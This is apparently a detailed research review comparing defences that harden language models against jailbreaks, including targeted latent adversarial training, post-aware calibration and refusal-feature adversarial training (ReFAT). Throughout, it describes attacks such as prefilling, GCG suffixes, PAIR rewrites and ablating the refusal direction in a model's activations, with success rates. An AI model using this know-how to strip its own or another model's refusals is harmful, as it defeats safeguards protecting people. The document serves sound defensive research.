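Obtaining a target therefore takes work, because someone has to produce harmful text. Sheshadri and colleagues used language models for this. They gave Mistral-7B examples from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and prompted it to write more. They kept requests of medium length, grouped them by meaning and took one from each group for variety. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals.

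The prompts' style can matter too. Xhonneux and colleagues trained on requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that are mostly commands, always paired with the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." In chats with their own models and one trained by R2D2, they found that the models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests when phrased in another style. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?"

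*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises latent adversarial training for needing more than 150,000 samples, but the number of harmful examples can be much smaller. Hu and colleagues used 1,600 harmful prompts, and drew on a version of UltraChat with about 200,000 conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.

The adversary's target can be something other than a harmful answer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from a personality questionnaire. The adversary pushes the model to agree with the undesirable statements, and the model is trained to keep giving the response that fits the desired trait. This method needs no harmful text, but it protects against jailbreaks only if resistance to bad self-descriptions carries over to harmful requests.

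### Why the names don't match

On a harmful prompt, maximising the loss on the desired output $y$ is the same as pushing the model away from refusal, since both minimise $\log P_\delta(y)$. Researchers still classify this adversary in different ways.

Sheshadri and colleagues use "untargeted" for an adversary that works only to stop the model from refusing. Xhonneux and colleagues had mentioned this kind of adversary as an option for future work, either alone or alongside the harmful target. It needs more information than the untargeted adversary in Casper and colleagues' chat experiments, because someone has to pick out the prompts that the model should refuse. Half of the targeted attack loss also pushes the model away from refusal, so an adversary that does this isn't necessarily untargeted.

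Chen and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which targeted latent adversarial training raises the probability of a fixed harmful completion and has no away term. One of their examples is a method from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*. But the adversary in that method uses no harmful completion. It subtracts part of the refusal feature, which is the difference between the model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues put another method that works this way in a separate family, and in their abstract they call the general approach "targeted activation ablation", where "targeted" refers to a particular internal signal instead of a particular output.

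Yi and colleagues describe the methods of Casper and colleagues and of Sheshadri and colleagues as removing refusal features, although neither method computes one. They also attribute a row labelled "LAT" in their comparison tables to Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues never trained a model against jailbreaks, so the results in that row probably come from an away-from-refusal adversary.

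A reader comparing results should therefore check whether the adversary's loss includes the probability of a harmful answer. Without that term, the adversary can choose a perturbation like A.

### Post-aware calibration

Apart from its adversary, Yi and colleagues' training method resembles the others. The model learns to refuse harmful prompts with the perturbation present, and a second loss on general text protects its other abilities. Their main addition comes after training. Adversarial training made their models refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, which they call pseudo-harmful. Their measurements suggest this happened because training moved the hidden states of pseudo-harmful prompts from near those of harmless prompts to a region between those of harmless and harmful ones.

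Post-aware calibration moves them back while the model is running, without changing its weights. At each layer, Yi and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate pseudo-harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from the hidden state $h$ and converts it into a probability that the prompt is pseudo-harmful. If this probability exceeds a threshold $p_0$ close to zero, the method replaces $h$ with

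$$\tilde h = h+\frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-(w\cdot h+b)}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This is the smallest shift that brings the classifier's probability down to $p_0$. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.01, which corresponds to a score of −4.6. If a prompt scores 2 and $w$ has length 3, the method moves the hidden state by 6.6/3, or 2.2, in the direction opposite $w$.

On 130 pseudo-harmful prompts, calibration reduced the trained models' refusal rate from 52% to 36% for Llama-3-8B, from 83% to 45% for Mistral-7B and from 49% to 33% for Gemma-7B. The original models refused 10%, 23% and 13%, so calibration reversed only part of the increase in refusals. The 36% figure for Llama-3 is uncertain because the main results table gives 26% for what appears to be the same calibrated model.

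The effect on safety is harder to interpret. Yi and colleagues say that the shift applies only to pseudo-harmful prompts, but the classifier never sees harmful prompts in training. A harmful prompt probably looks more like a pseudo-harmful one than a plainly harmless one. If so, the method would shift it toward the harmless side too and make refusal less likely. The Mistral-7B results fit this expectation, since calibration raised the success rate of Adaptive Attack, a jailbreak that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens, from 11% to 26%. For Llama-3-8B the rate fell from 68% to 14%, and for Gemma-7B it was zero either way. Yi and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to that model's weaker safety training. They don't explain why moving hidden states toward harmless prompts should make Llama-3 refuse more jailbreaks, and that improvement accounts for most of the method's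 success against this attack on Llama-3.

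## Does a harmful target make a model harder to jailbreak?

A harmful target makes Llama-3-8B harder to jailbreak on average. Two research groups have trained this model both against a targeted adversary and against one that only pushes it away from refusing, and both found a lower average attack success rate with the target. The benefit varied a lot between attacks, and neither group ran the comparison on a second model.

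### Building up the defence on Llama-2

Sheshadri and colleagues began with refusal training on Llama-2-7B-chat, then tried adding either R2D2, or a targeted embedding-space adversary, or their full method. The full method combines that adversary with targeted perturbations of the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own size limit.

They attacked every model with direct requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, many-shot prompts combined with GCG, and AutoPrompt, a predecessor of GCG that also uses gradients to search for attack strings. They ran each training method with three random seeds and graded the answers with StrongREJECT. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

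| Llama-2-7B-chat | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Targeted, embedding space only | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Targeted, embedding space and four layers | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

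Refusal training alone helped against prefilling and many-shot prompts, but GCG succeeded slightly more often than before, and results varied so much between seeds that the standard error for GCG was about 10 percentage points. The full targeted method brought every attack's success rate below 3%. R2D2 did equally well against GCG, the attack it trains on, and marginally better against AutoPrompt. But PAIR and prefilling succeeded about two and a half times as often against R2D2 as against the full method, even though R2D2 took over 700 times as much computation.

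Most of the improvement came with the embedding-space adversary. Adding the four layers lowered the PAIR and prefilling rates by less than the standard errors. The layers look more useful when Sheshadri and colleagues grade the same attacks with the HarmBench project's grader instead. With that grader, adding the layers cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%.

The Llama-2 runs show that adversarial training with a harmful target beats refusal training. But none of them used an untargeted adversary, so the benefit could have come from the perturbations alone.

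### Taking the target away

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-instruct. They trained one model with the full targeted method and another with an away-from-refusal adversary, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Llama-3-8B-instruct | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
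| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Away-from-refusal adversary | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Targeted adversary | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Compared with refusal training, training against the targeted adversary cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%, prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the untargeted version as comparable to or slightly worse than the targeted one in most cases, and much worse against prefilling and GCG. This understates the difference on PAIR, where the gap is 6.6 points, almost the same as the 6.7 points for GCG. Both gaps are several times the standard error. On the other three attacks, both models are at or near zero, so those results don't distinguish the two adversaries.

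The untargeted adversary also did worse than plain refusal training against prefilling and GCG. Prefilling succeeded nearly three times as often, and GCG about twice as often. The untargeted adversary did better than plain refusal training against PAIR and many-shot prompts, and it reduced the model's general ability slightly less than the targeted adversary did.

### Weak points in the comparison

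The graders disagree widely. On the original Llama-2 model, the many-shot attack succeeded 21% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 95% according to the HarmBench grader. On Llama-3 with refusal training, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 60% according to the HarmBench grader. Both graders rank refusal training and the targeted method in the same order for every attack on Llama-3 where the two methods' results differ, but Sheshadri and colleagues report only StrongREJECT grades for the untargeted model.

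The false successes they suspected in StrongREJECT's counts could matter a great deal for rates of 1% or 3%, but they are unlikely to account for the gap on prefilling. To bring the untargeted model's 37.5% down to 6.8%, more than 80% of its counted successes would have to be false, and all of the targeted model's would have to be real. The corresponding figure for PAIR is 67%, so false successes could more easily account for that gap.

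It is also unclear how closely the two training runs matched. Both included the embedding-space adversary, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't make clear whether that adversary also lost its harmful target in the untargeted run. If it kept the target, the untargeted model still received some targeted training, and the table probably understates the benefit of a target. They chose perturbation budgets by trying several, but they don't say whether they did this separately for the untargeted run. A budget that suits one adversary could be too large or too small for the other.

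The comparison doesn't include a Llama-3 model trained with only the embedding-space adversary, so it can't show how much of the targeted model's lead over refusal training comes from attacking the deeper layers.

A person may also be able to jailbreak a model on which six attacks rarely succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues found their targeted Llama-3 models relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they still managed it. One successful prompt needed no automated search or access to the weights. In it, a supposed student of 20th-century history, who had heard someone mention Molotov cocktails, asked about their history and then how to make one.

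### Why would the target matter most for prefilling and GCG?

Sheshadri and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it. The explanation below is a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

One part of the defence loss makes the harmful answer less likely, presumably by lowering the probability of each harmful token given the ones before it. From the second token on, the model is in the same position as after a prefilling attack, with a harmful answer already under way. Refusal training with this term therefore gives the model some practice against prefilling even without an adversary, which fits the fall from 48.8% to 13.5%.

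The adversary changes how strongly training pushes the model away from a harmful token, because that push is proportional to the token's current probability. Suppose that halfway through a harmful answer, the unperturbed model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.6. The adversary perturbs only the prompt, but it can still change that probability because the model uses the prompt to predict every token of its answer.

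| Perturbation | Probability of the next harmful token | Strength of the push against it, relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal training) | 0.60 | 1 |
| Away from refusal, ending in gibberish | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Toward the harmful answer | 0.95 | 1.6 |

An untargeted perturbation that makes the model incoherent leaves the update almost nothing to correct. The model then gets less training in abandoning a harmful answer than it would with no perturbation. This would explain the untargeted model's poor performance against prefilling, if that run kept the same two-part defence loss.

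Other evidence supports the premise that ordinary safety training protects mainly the start of an answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started the model's answers to 100 harmful AdvBench requests with harmful openings of increasing length. The attack succeeded more often as the openings got longer. They also cite earlier work that found the first refusing word usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal. An adversary that only attacks the refusal trains the model to defend those opening words, which a prefilling attack skips.

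Xie and colleagues train on answers that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens and then turn into a refusal. Adding such examples to untargeted latent training would test the hypothesis that a harmful target helps against prefilling attacks mainly by giving the model practice with harmful openings. If the prefilling gap closed, the hypothesis would hold.

A GCG attacker's goal resembles the targeted adversary's. Yi and colleagues describe attacks of this type as searching for tokens that make the model begin its response with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". The targeted adversary should therefore find perturbations more like those GCG strings cause than the untargeted adversary does.

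Results from the other attacks offer little support for this half of the explanation. AutoPrompt has the same aim as GCG, and many-shot prompting was combined with GCG, yet the untargeted model resisted both. Those attacks may have been too weak against these models to reveal a difference.

### A second comparison on Llama-3

Yi and colleagues compared their own defence with several others on the same model, including the targeted method and one they label "LAT", which is probably the away-from-refusal adversary. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and graded the answers with the HarmBench classifier. Their attacks were GCG, PAIR, Adaptive Attack and two based on human-written jailbreak prompts. The averages below also include plain requests, and all figures are percentages.

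| Requests | Model | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive Attack | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Original | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 31.8 |
| HarmBench | Untargeted | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 21.6 |
| HarmBench | Targeted | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| AdvBench | Original | 28.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 34.9 |
| AdvBench | Untargeted | 26.0 | 40.0 | 77.0 | 28.4 |
| AdvBench | Targeted | 4.0 | 27.0 | 67.0 | 16.8 |
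| JailbreakBench | Original | 28.0 | 51.0 | 93.0 | 32.6 |
| JailbreakBench | Untargeted | 1.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 | 18.2 |
| JailbreakBench | Targeted | 1.0 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 7.5 |

The target lowered both the average attack success rate and PAIR's success rate on all three sets. This agrees with the PAIR gap in the first study and suggests that a target helps against reworded requests as well as attacks that force a particular opening. The largest differences are on Adaptive Attack, which the untargeted adversary barely affected. Yi and colleagues group it with GCG as an attack that aims for specific tokens, so the result fits the hypothesis about compliant openings.

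The results against GCG are less consistent. Models trained with the two adversaries resisted it almost equally well on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the gap was large only on AdvBench. Yi and colleagues tested the same trained models on all three sets, yet GCG's success rate against the untargeted model ranged from 1% to 26%, and Adaptive Attack's success rate against the targeted model ranged from 13% to 67%. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so any single result is weak evidence. In one result, the untargeted model did better on HarmBench requests against GPTFUZZER, which automatically rewrites human-made jailbreak templates. The attack succeeded 0.4% of the time against the untargeted model and 6.3% against the targeted one.

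The targeted model may lead partly because it is more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. It refused 44.6% of the study's pseudo-harmful prompts, against 37.2% for the untargeted model. That difference seems too small to explain a fall from 85.5% to 12.9% on Adaptive Attack, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps. The study did not test prefilling, the attack for which a target made the most difference in the first comparison.

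### Targeted training on other models

Other groups have rerun targeted training without also running an untargeted version. Chen and colleagues used targeted training as a baseline for their target-free method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives the most detailed results, for four models from three developers.

That study applied 12 jailbreak methods to 404 harmful requests, producing 4,848 test prompts. Six methods put the request in a template, such as one that asks the model to play an unscrupulous character, and the other six rewrite it, mostly to make it more persuasive. The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score on a 100-point scale. A language model also rated the fluency of each model's replies to the plain harmful requests, and all four original models scored close to 100.

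| Model | Safety before | Safety after targeted training | Fluency after targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 100.0 |

Safety improved on every model, which is good evidence that targeted training beats no extra training beyond the Llama models in the original study. The Llama-3.1 safety score is misleading, though. Its fluency of 31.6 corresponds to a little over 2 on the grader's five-point scale, where 2 means text disorganised enough to seriously impair understanding. Answering harmful requests with broken text scores as safe because it gives no usable instructions, but the model hasn't learned to refuse properly. It also lost most of its ability to follow ordinary instructions.

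Sheshadri and colleagues saw nothing like this on the closely related Llama-3-8B, so the rerun's settings are a likely cause. The rerun used the same perturbation budget of 6.0 and 500 training steps for all four models, and its objective lacks the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues added to a similar loss. Either could have made the training too strong for Llama-3.1. With the same settings, Qwen-2.5 lost almost nothing and stayed the easiest of the four to jailbreak.

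## How does training against removal of the refusal feature work?

In refusal-feature ablation, the trainer measures which part of the hidden state is associated with refusing, removes it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This requires neither a gradient search to find each perturbation nor a set of harmful answers. The targeted adversary needs both, and the away-from-refusal adversary needs the gradient search.

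### A direction that goes with refusing

The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. At those tokens the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. The refusal feature at a given layer and token is the difference between two averages:

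$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being short instructions in English.

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal did most to stop refusals, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers because a vector that late may represent little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals, and removing it would only stop the model from writing that word. For Llama-3-8B, the chosen vector came from layer 12 of 32.

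They then tested whether the feature is needed for refusal by removing it at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but with the feature removed they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. To test whether the feature is enough to cause refusal, they added it at the layer it was extracted from while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused those too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

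The evidence that refusal depends on the feature is weaker for Llama-2. Arditi and colleagues also built the removal into the models' weights, which has exactly the same effect. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), the edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests. With Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it did so for 22.6%. The edited Qwen-7B complied with more than 70% either way. Llama-2 can apparently still refuse without the feature if a system prompt encourages it.

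The name "refusal feature" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues say the vector could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes refusal's heavy dependence on one direction to repetitive training data, based on a case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Refusals in training sets tend to open with the same few words, so the gradients from those words keep pushing the hidden states the same way. When Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals with varied openings, the changes spread over more directions, and removing a single vector weakened refusal less. The study covers only one small model, but its explanation agrees with the evidence that ordinary safety training mainly protects the start of an answer.

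### Taking the feature out

Let $\hat r$ be the refusal feature scaled to length one. The component of a hidden state $h$ along the feature is $\hat r^\top h$, which is what you get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Arditi and colleagues set this component to zero. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, set it to the average value for harmless prompts:

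$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)+\hat r\,\bar c$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average of $\hat r^\top h$ over a set of harmless prompts.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, $h=(2,1)$, and the refusal feature is $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The component of $h$ along the feature is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.0$. Removing it subtracts $2.0\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no component along the feature. If the average component for harmless prompts is 0.5, the last term adds back $(0.3,0.4)$, and the result is $(1.1,-0.2)$. Neither step changes the part of $h$ at right angles to the feature.

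The correction matters more for some models than others. In Gemma-2B, harmless prompts have values close to zero along the feature, so zeroing the component makes a harmful prompt look harmless. In Llama-3-8B, the values for harmless prompts are further from zero. Yu and colleagues found in small early experiments that plain zeroing damaged the model's performance, and they suspect this was because it produced hidden states unlike any the model had processed before.

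### ReFAT, step by step

Yu and colleagues call their training method refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. It works like this:

1. Every four training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and compute a refusal feature for each layer.
2. Take a batch of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. With probability 0.5, take the feature out of the hidden states of these requests, at every layer in the last three quarters of the model.
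3. Compute the loss on the refusals, whether or not the feature is there.
4. Take a batch of ordinary requests with helpful answers, leave the hidden states alone, and compute the loss on the answers.
5. Add the two losses, update the weights, and continue with new batches.

In the notation of the earlier losses, with $p$ for the probability of removal and $P_{-r}$ for the model's probabilities while the feature is missing, the model minimises:

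$$-p\,\log P_{-r}(y\mid x)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\log P(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term is adversarial. A model that refuses only because of the refusal feature does badly on this term, so training pushes it to find other evidence that a request is harmful. The second term keeps the model refusing when the feature is present. The feature drifts as the weights change, so the method recomputes it often. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

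This adversary is much cruder than the ones in the earlier sections. It applies the same vector to every harmful prompt in a batch, and it has no perturbation budget because the data determine the vector's length. It also needs no harmful answers. Since it never computes a gradient with respect to the perturbation, it requires only a few extra passes through the model.

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They went through the data once. In preliminary runs, longer training made the models easier to attack.

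### What the pseudo-code subtracts

Yu and colleagues describe step 2 as ablating the feature, but unlike the ablation formula above, their training formula and pseudo-code subtract the whole difference vector $r$ from the hidden state. They don't use a projection, so the amount subtracted doesn't depend on how strongly the prompt expresses the feature. They also omit the harmless-average term, which they say slowed training and brought little improvement.

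It may have brought so little because the average harmful state minus $r$ is exactly the average harmless state, so subtraction and ablation with the correction give the same result for an average harmful prompt. Their results differ for every other prompt. Suppose harmful prompts average 2.0 along the feature and harmless ones 0.5, so that $r$ has length 1.5.

| Harmful prompt | Component before | After corrected ablation | After subtracting $r$ |
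|---|---|---|---|
| Looks mildly harmful | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Looks blatantly harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ablation removes all the information the refusal feature carries about a prompt. Subtraction moves all harmful prompts by the same distance, so the blatantly harmful ones are still distinguishable, and the model gets less training in refusing them without that information.

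Subtracting at many layers raises a second problem. A subtraction at layer 8 stays in the residual stream, so subtracting the full difference again at layer 9 would shift the state about twice as far as intended, and the excess would grow with each further layer. Ablation largely avoids this, because once the component is at the harmless average, ablating again changes little. Yu and colleagues may have handled the repeated subtraction in their code, but their pseudo-code doesn't show whether they did. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) notes that ReFAT has no official implementation, so others can't easily check.

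The notation covers only the hidden states of the last token in the user's turn, where Yu and colleagues think the model decides whether to comply. Arditi and colleagues instead removed the feature at every token.

### Do jailbreaks work by lowering the feature?

Training against removal of the refusal feature should help with real attacks if those attacks also weaken the feature. Arditi and colleagues found evidence of this using a single adversarial suffix that jailbreaks Qwen-1.8B. When they appended it to 128 harmful instructions, the feature, normally strong on such instructions, fell to about its usual level on harmless ones. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also affected the eight attention heads (parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens) that contribute most to the feature. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with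 the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead.

Yu and colleagues extended the test to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They attacked each model on 400 HarmBench requests with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of hand-written jailbreak templates. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured the shift in the average hidden state from the plain request to the jailbreak version, then computed the cosine similarity between this shift and the reversed refusal feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

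All four attacks moved the hidden states against the feature in all but the earliest layers, and much more than a random baseline would predict. But for Llama-3 and Mistral the cosine similarity went no higher than about 0.5. The square of the cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the feature, so about three quarters or more of the squared length was in other directions. Some of that is bound to be a harmless side effect of a longer and stranger prompt, but the measurement doesn't show how much.

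Coalson and Hong replicated this result with the same four attacks and also tested PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, and FlipAttack, which reverses word order. All six attacks weakened the refusal feature, by up to 83%.

This correlation does not establish that lowering the refusal feature makes the attacks work. So Yu and colleagues reran the successful jailbreak prompts while holding the activations' component along the feature at its average for the original, undisguised requests. This disabled nearly all the attacks. The same treatment hardly changed the models' benchmark scores, with Llama-3 going from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench, so the attacks did not fail because the models had stopped working.

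The restoration test isn't conclusive, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the feature makes models refuse nearly anything, including questions about yoga. Turning the feature up may therefore make a model refuse a jailbreak prompt however the jailbreak worked. The steady MT-Bench score partly answers this objection, since a model that refused everything would score badly. The score is also puzzling, because Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that holding the feature at the level it has on harmful prompts should make the model refuse ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. A cleaner control would hold the feature at the same level on the harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, and count the refusals.

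### Is removal the worst case?

Yu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that removing the refusal feature approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could find. If so, a trainer could skip the gradient search without making the training less effective.

To test this, they took HarmBench requests that a model refuses and added a unit-length vector to its hidden states at all layers. They did this with the refusal feature and 99 random vectors, and ranked the 100 by how much each favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. The refusal features from the last few layers ranked close to the top.

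Outperforming random vectors is weak evidence that the refusal feature is close to the worst-case perturbation. In Llama-3-8B, a random vector's cosine with any given direction is typically only about 1/64, and the best of 99 would reach about 0.04. For small perturbations, the effect on the loss is roughly proportional to the cosine with the gradient, so a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would beat all 99 almost every time while doing only a tenth of the damage of the true worst case. The ranking shows that the refusal feature matters more than random directions, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown more directly. Yu and colleagues did not make the comparison they needed, which was with a perturbation of the same length found by projected gradient descent.

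Another weakness is that the good ranks came from the last few layers. Arditi and colleagues excluded candidates from those layers because a vector there may encode only the first word of a refusal. The test also adds a vector of length one, whereas ReFAT subtracts the full difference.

The printed formulas are also odd. The safety score is a ratio of two log-probabilities, $\log P(y)/\log P(\tilde y)$, instead of the logarithm of a ratio. Both logarithms are negative, so this score falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The formula also adds the refusal feature where one would expect a subtraction. Read literally, the experiment shows that adding the refusal feature makes a model refuse. The surrounding text makes clear that Yu and colleagues meant the opposite, so these are probably notation errors.

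### ReFAT and targeted training on Llama-3-8B

The robustness results don't depend on that claim. Yu and colleagues attacked each model on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 and StrongREJECT. The targeted LAT model is the one that Sheshadri and colleagues released. "Ablation" means using the corrected formula to remove the refusal feature while the model runs. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

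| Llama-3-8B | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| Embedding space (CAT) | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| Targeted LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
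| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |

ReFAT did better than targeted LAT against PAIR and worse against GCG. The average success rate of the four text-based attacks was similar, at 7.8% against the ReFAT model and 9.0% against the targeted LAT model. AutoDAN and the human-written templates are weak evidence for comparing the two methods, because both succeeded less often against the original model than plain harmful requests did. The model answered plain harmful requests more often after ReFAT than after ordinary refusal training.

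ReFAT and targeted LAT differ most on ablation, where ReFAT brought the attack success rate down to 10.4% and targeted LAT only to 45.0%. ReFAT trains against this attack or a close variant of it, so the gap mostly shows that ReFAT learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on. An attacker can't remove a feature from a model running on a company's servers, so the ablation results matter mainly for models with public weights. They would matter for other models too if resistance to ablation reliably brought resistance to jailbreak prompts, but then ReFAT should have a clearer lead in the text columns.

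The comparison with targeted LAT isn't controlled. Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT, R2D2 and CAT on the same mixture of data, but they lacked the resources to do the same for LAT and used an existing model trained on different data. They also tried several removal probabilities and layer ranges for ReFAT on 40 AdvBench requests, but kept R2D2 and CAT at their default settings, which they considered already well tuned. They report no repeated runs. Any of this could easily explain the four-point gap on GCG, and could also explain the nine-point gap on PAIR.

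The case for ReFAT is stronger on the other two models, where Yu and colleagues trained every method themselves.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
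| Gemma-7B, CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

ReFAT has the lowest attack success rate under PAIR on all three models, and CAT is the closest method here to a targeted adversary on the same data. PAIR rewrites requests until they sound innocent, so a defence that teaches the model to recognise harm without its main signal might well help most against PAIR. Neither table includes prefilling, the attack where Sheshadri and colleagues found that a harmful target made the largest difference. Prefilling would have been a demanding test because ReFAT never trains on a harmful opening.

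### Where it fails, and whether it reproduces

Yu and colleagues compared how the original Llama-3 and the ReFAT-trained version respond when the refusal feature is removed. Asked for help with identity theft, the original model says "A sneaky question!" and then lists the steps. The ReFAT model also starts in a chatty tone, but then refuses or explains why the request is harmful. So the ReFAT model has some ability to switch to a refusal after a friendly opening, at least when removing the feature caused that opening.

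GCG attacks still succeeded in some cases, and Yu and colleagues show two. In one, the suffix contained the word "italiano", and the model apologised in Italian and then wrote code for attacking a web application. In the other, the suffix asked for mundane, incomplete speech, and the model explained a server exploit in slang. They attribute these failures to the prompts used to compute the refusal feature. The harmless instructions were in standard English, so the feature may not capture what harm looks like in other languages or registers, and removing it during training would not prepare the model for them. They propose computing the feature from more varied prompts. Nobody seems to have tested that proposal for ReFAT, and two examples don't show how common such failures are.

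A larger worry is that other groups have had trouble getting the same results. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they "could not reliably reproduce its reported results". Xie and colleagues built a related defence, DeepRefusal, which removes one fixed feature at random layers and tokens and also trains on answers with harmful openings. When they replaced the fixed feature with features recomputed during training, as in ReFAT, attacks that removed the feature from the trained Llama-3-8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, against 0.2% with the fixed feature. They report that the recomputed feature was very unstable and often did not meet the definition of a refusal feature, which must cause refusal when added and stop it when removed.

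That is a plausible weakness of ReFAT. Arditi and colleagues compared all their candidates before choosing one, but ReFAT uses the difference computed from 64 prompts at each layer without checking that removing it stops the model from refusing. If it doesn't, the model is trained against a harmless perturbation. However, Xie and colleagues changed one component of their own method and did not rerun ReFAT, and the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues measured remains the only published figure for the original.

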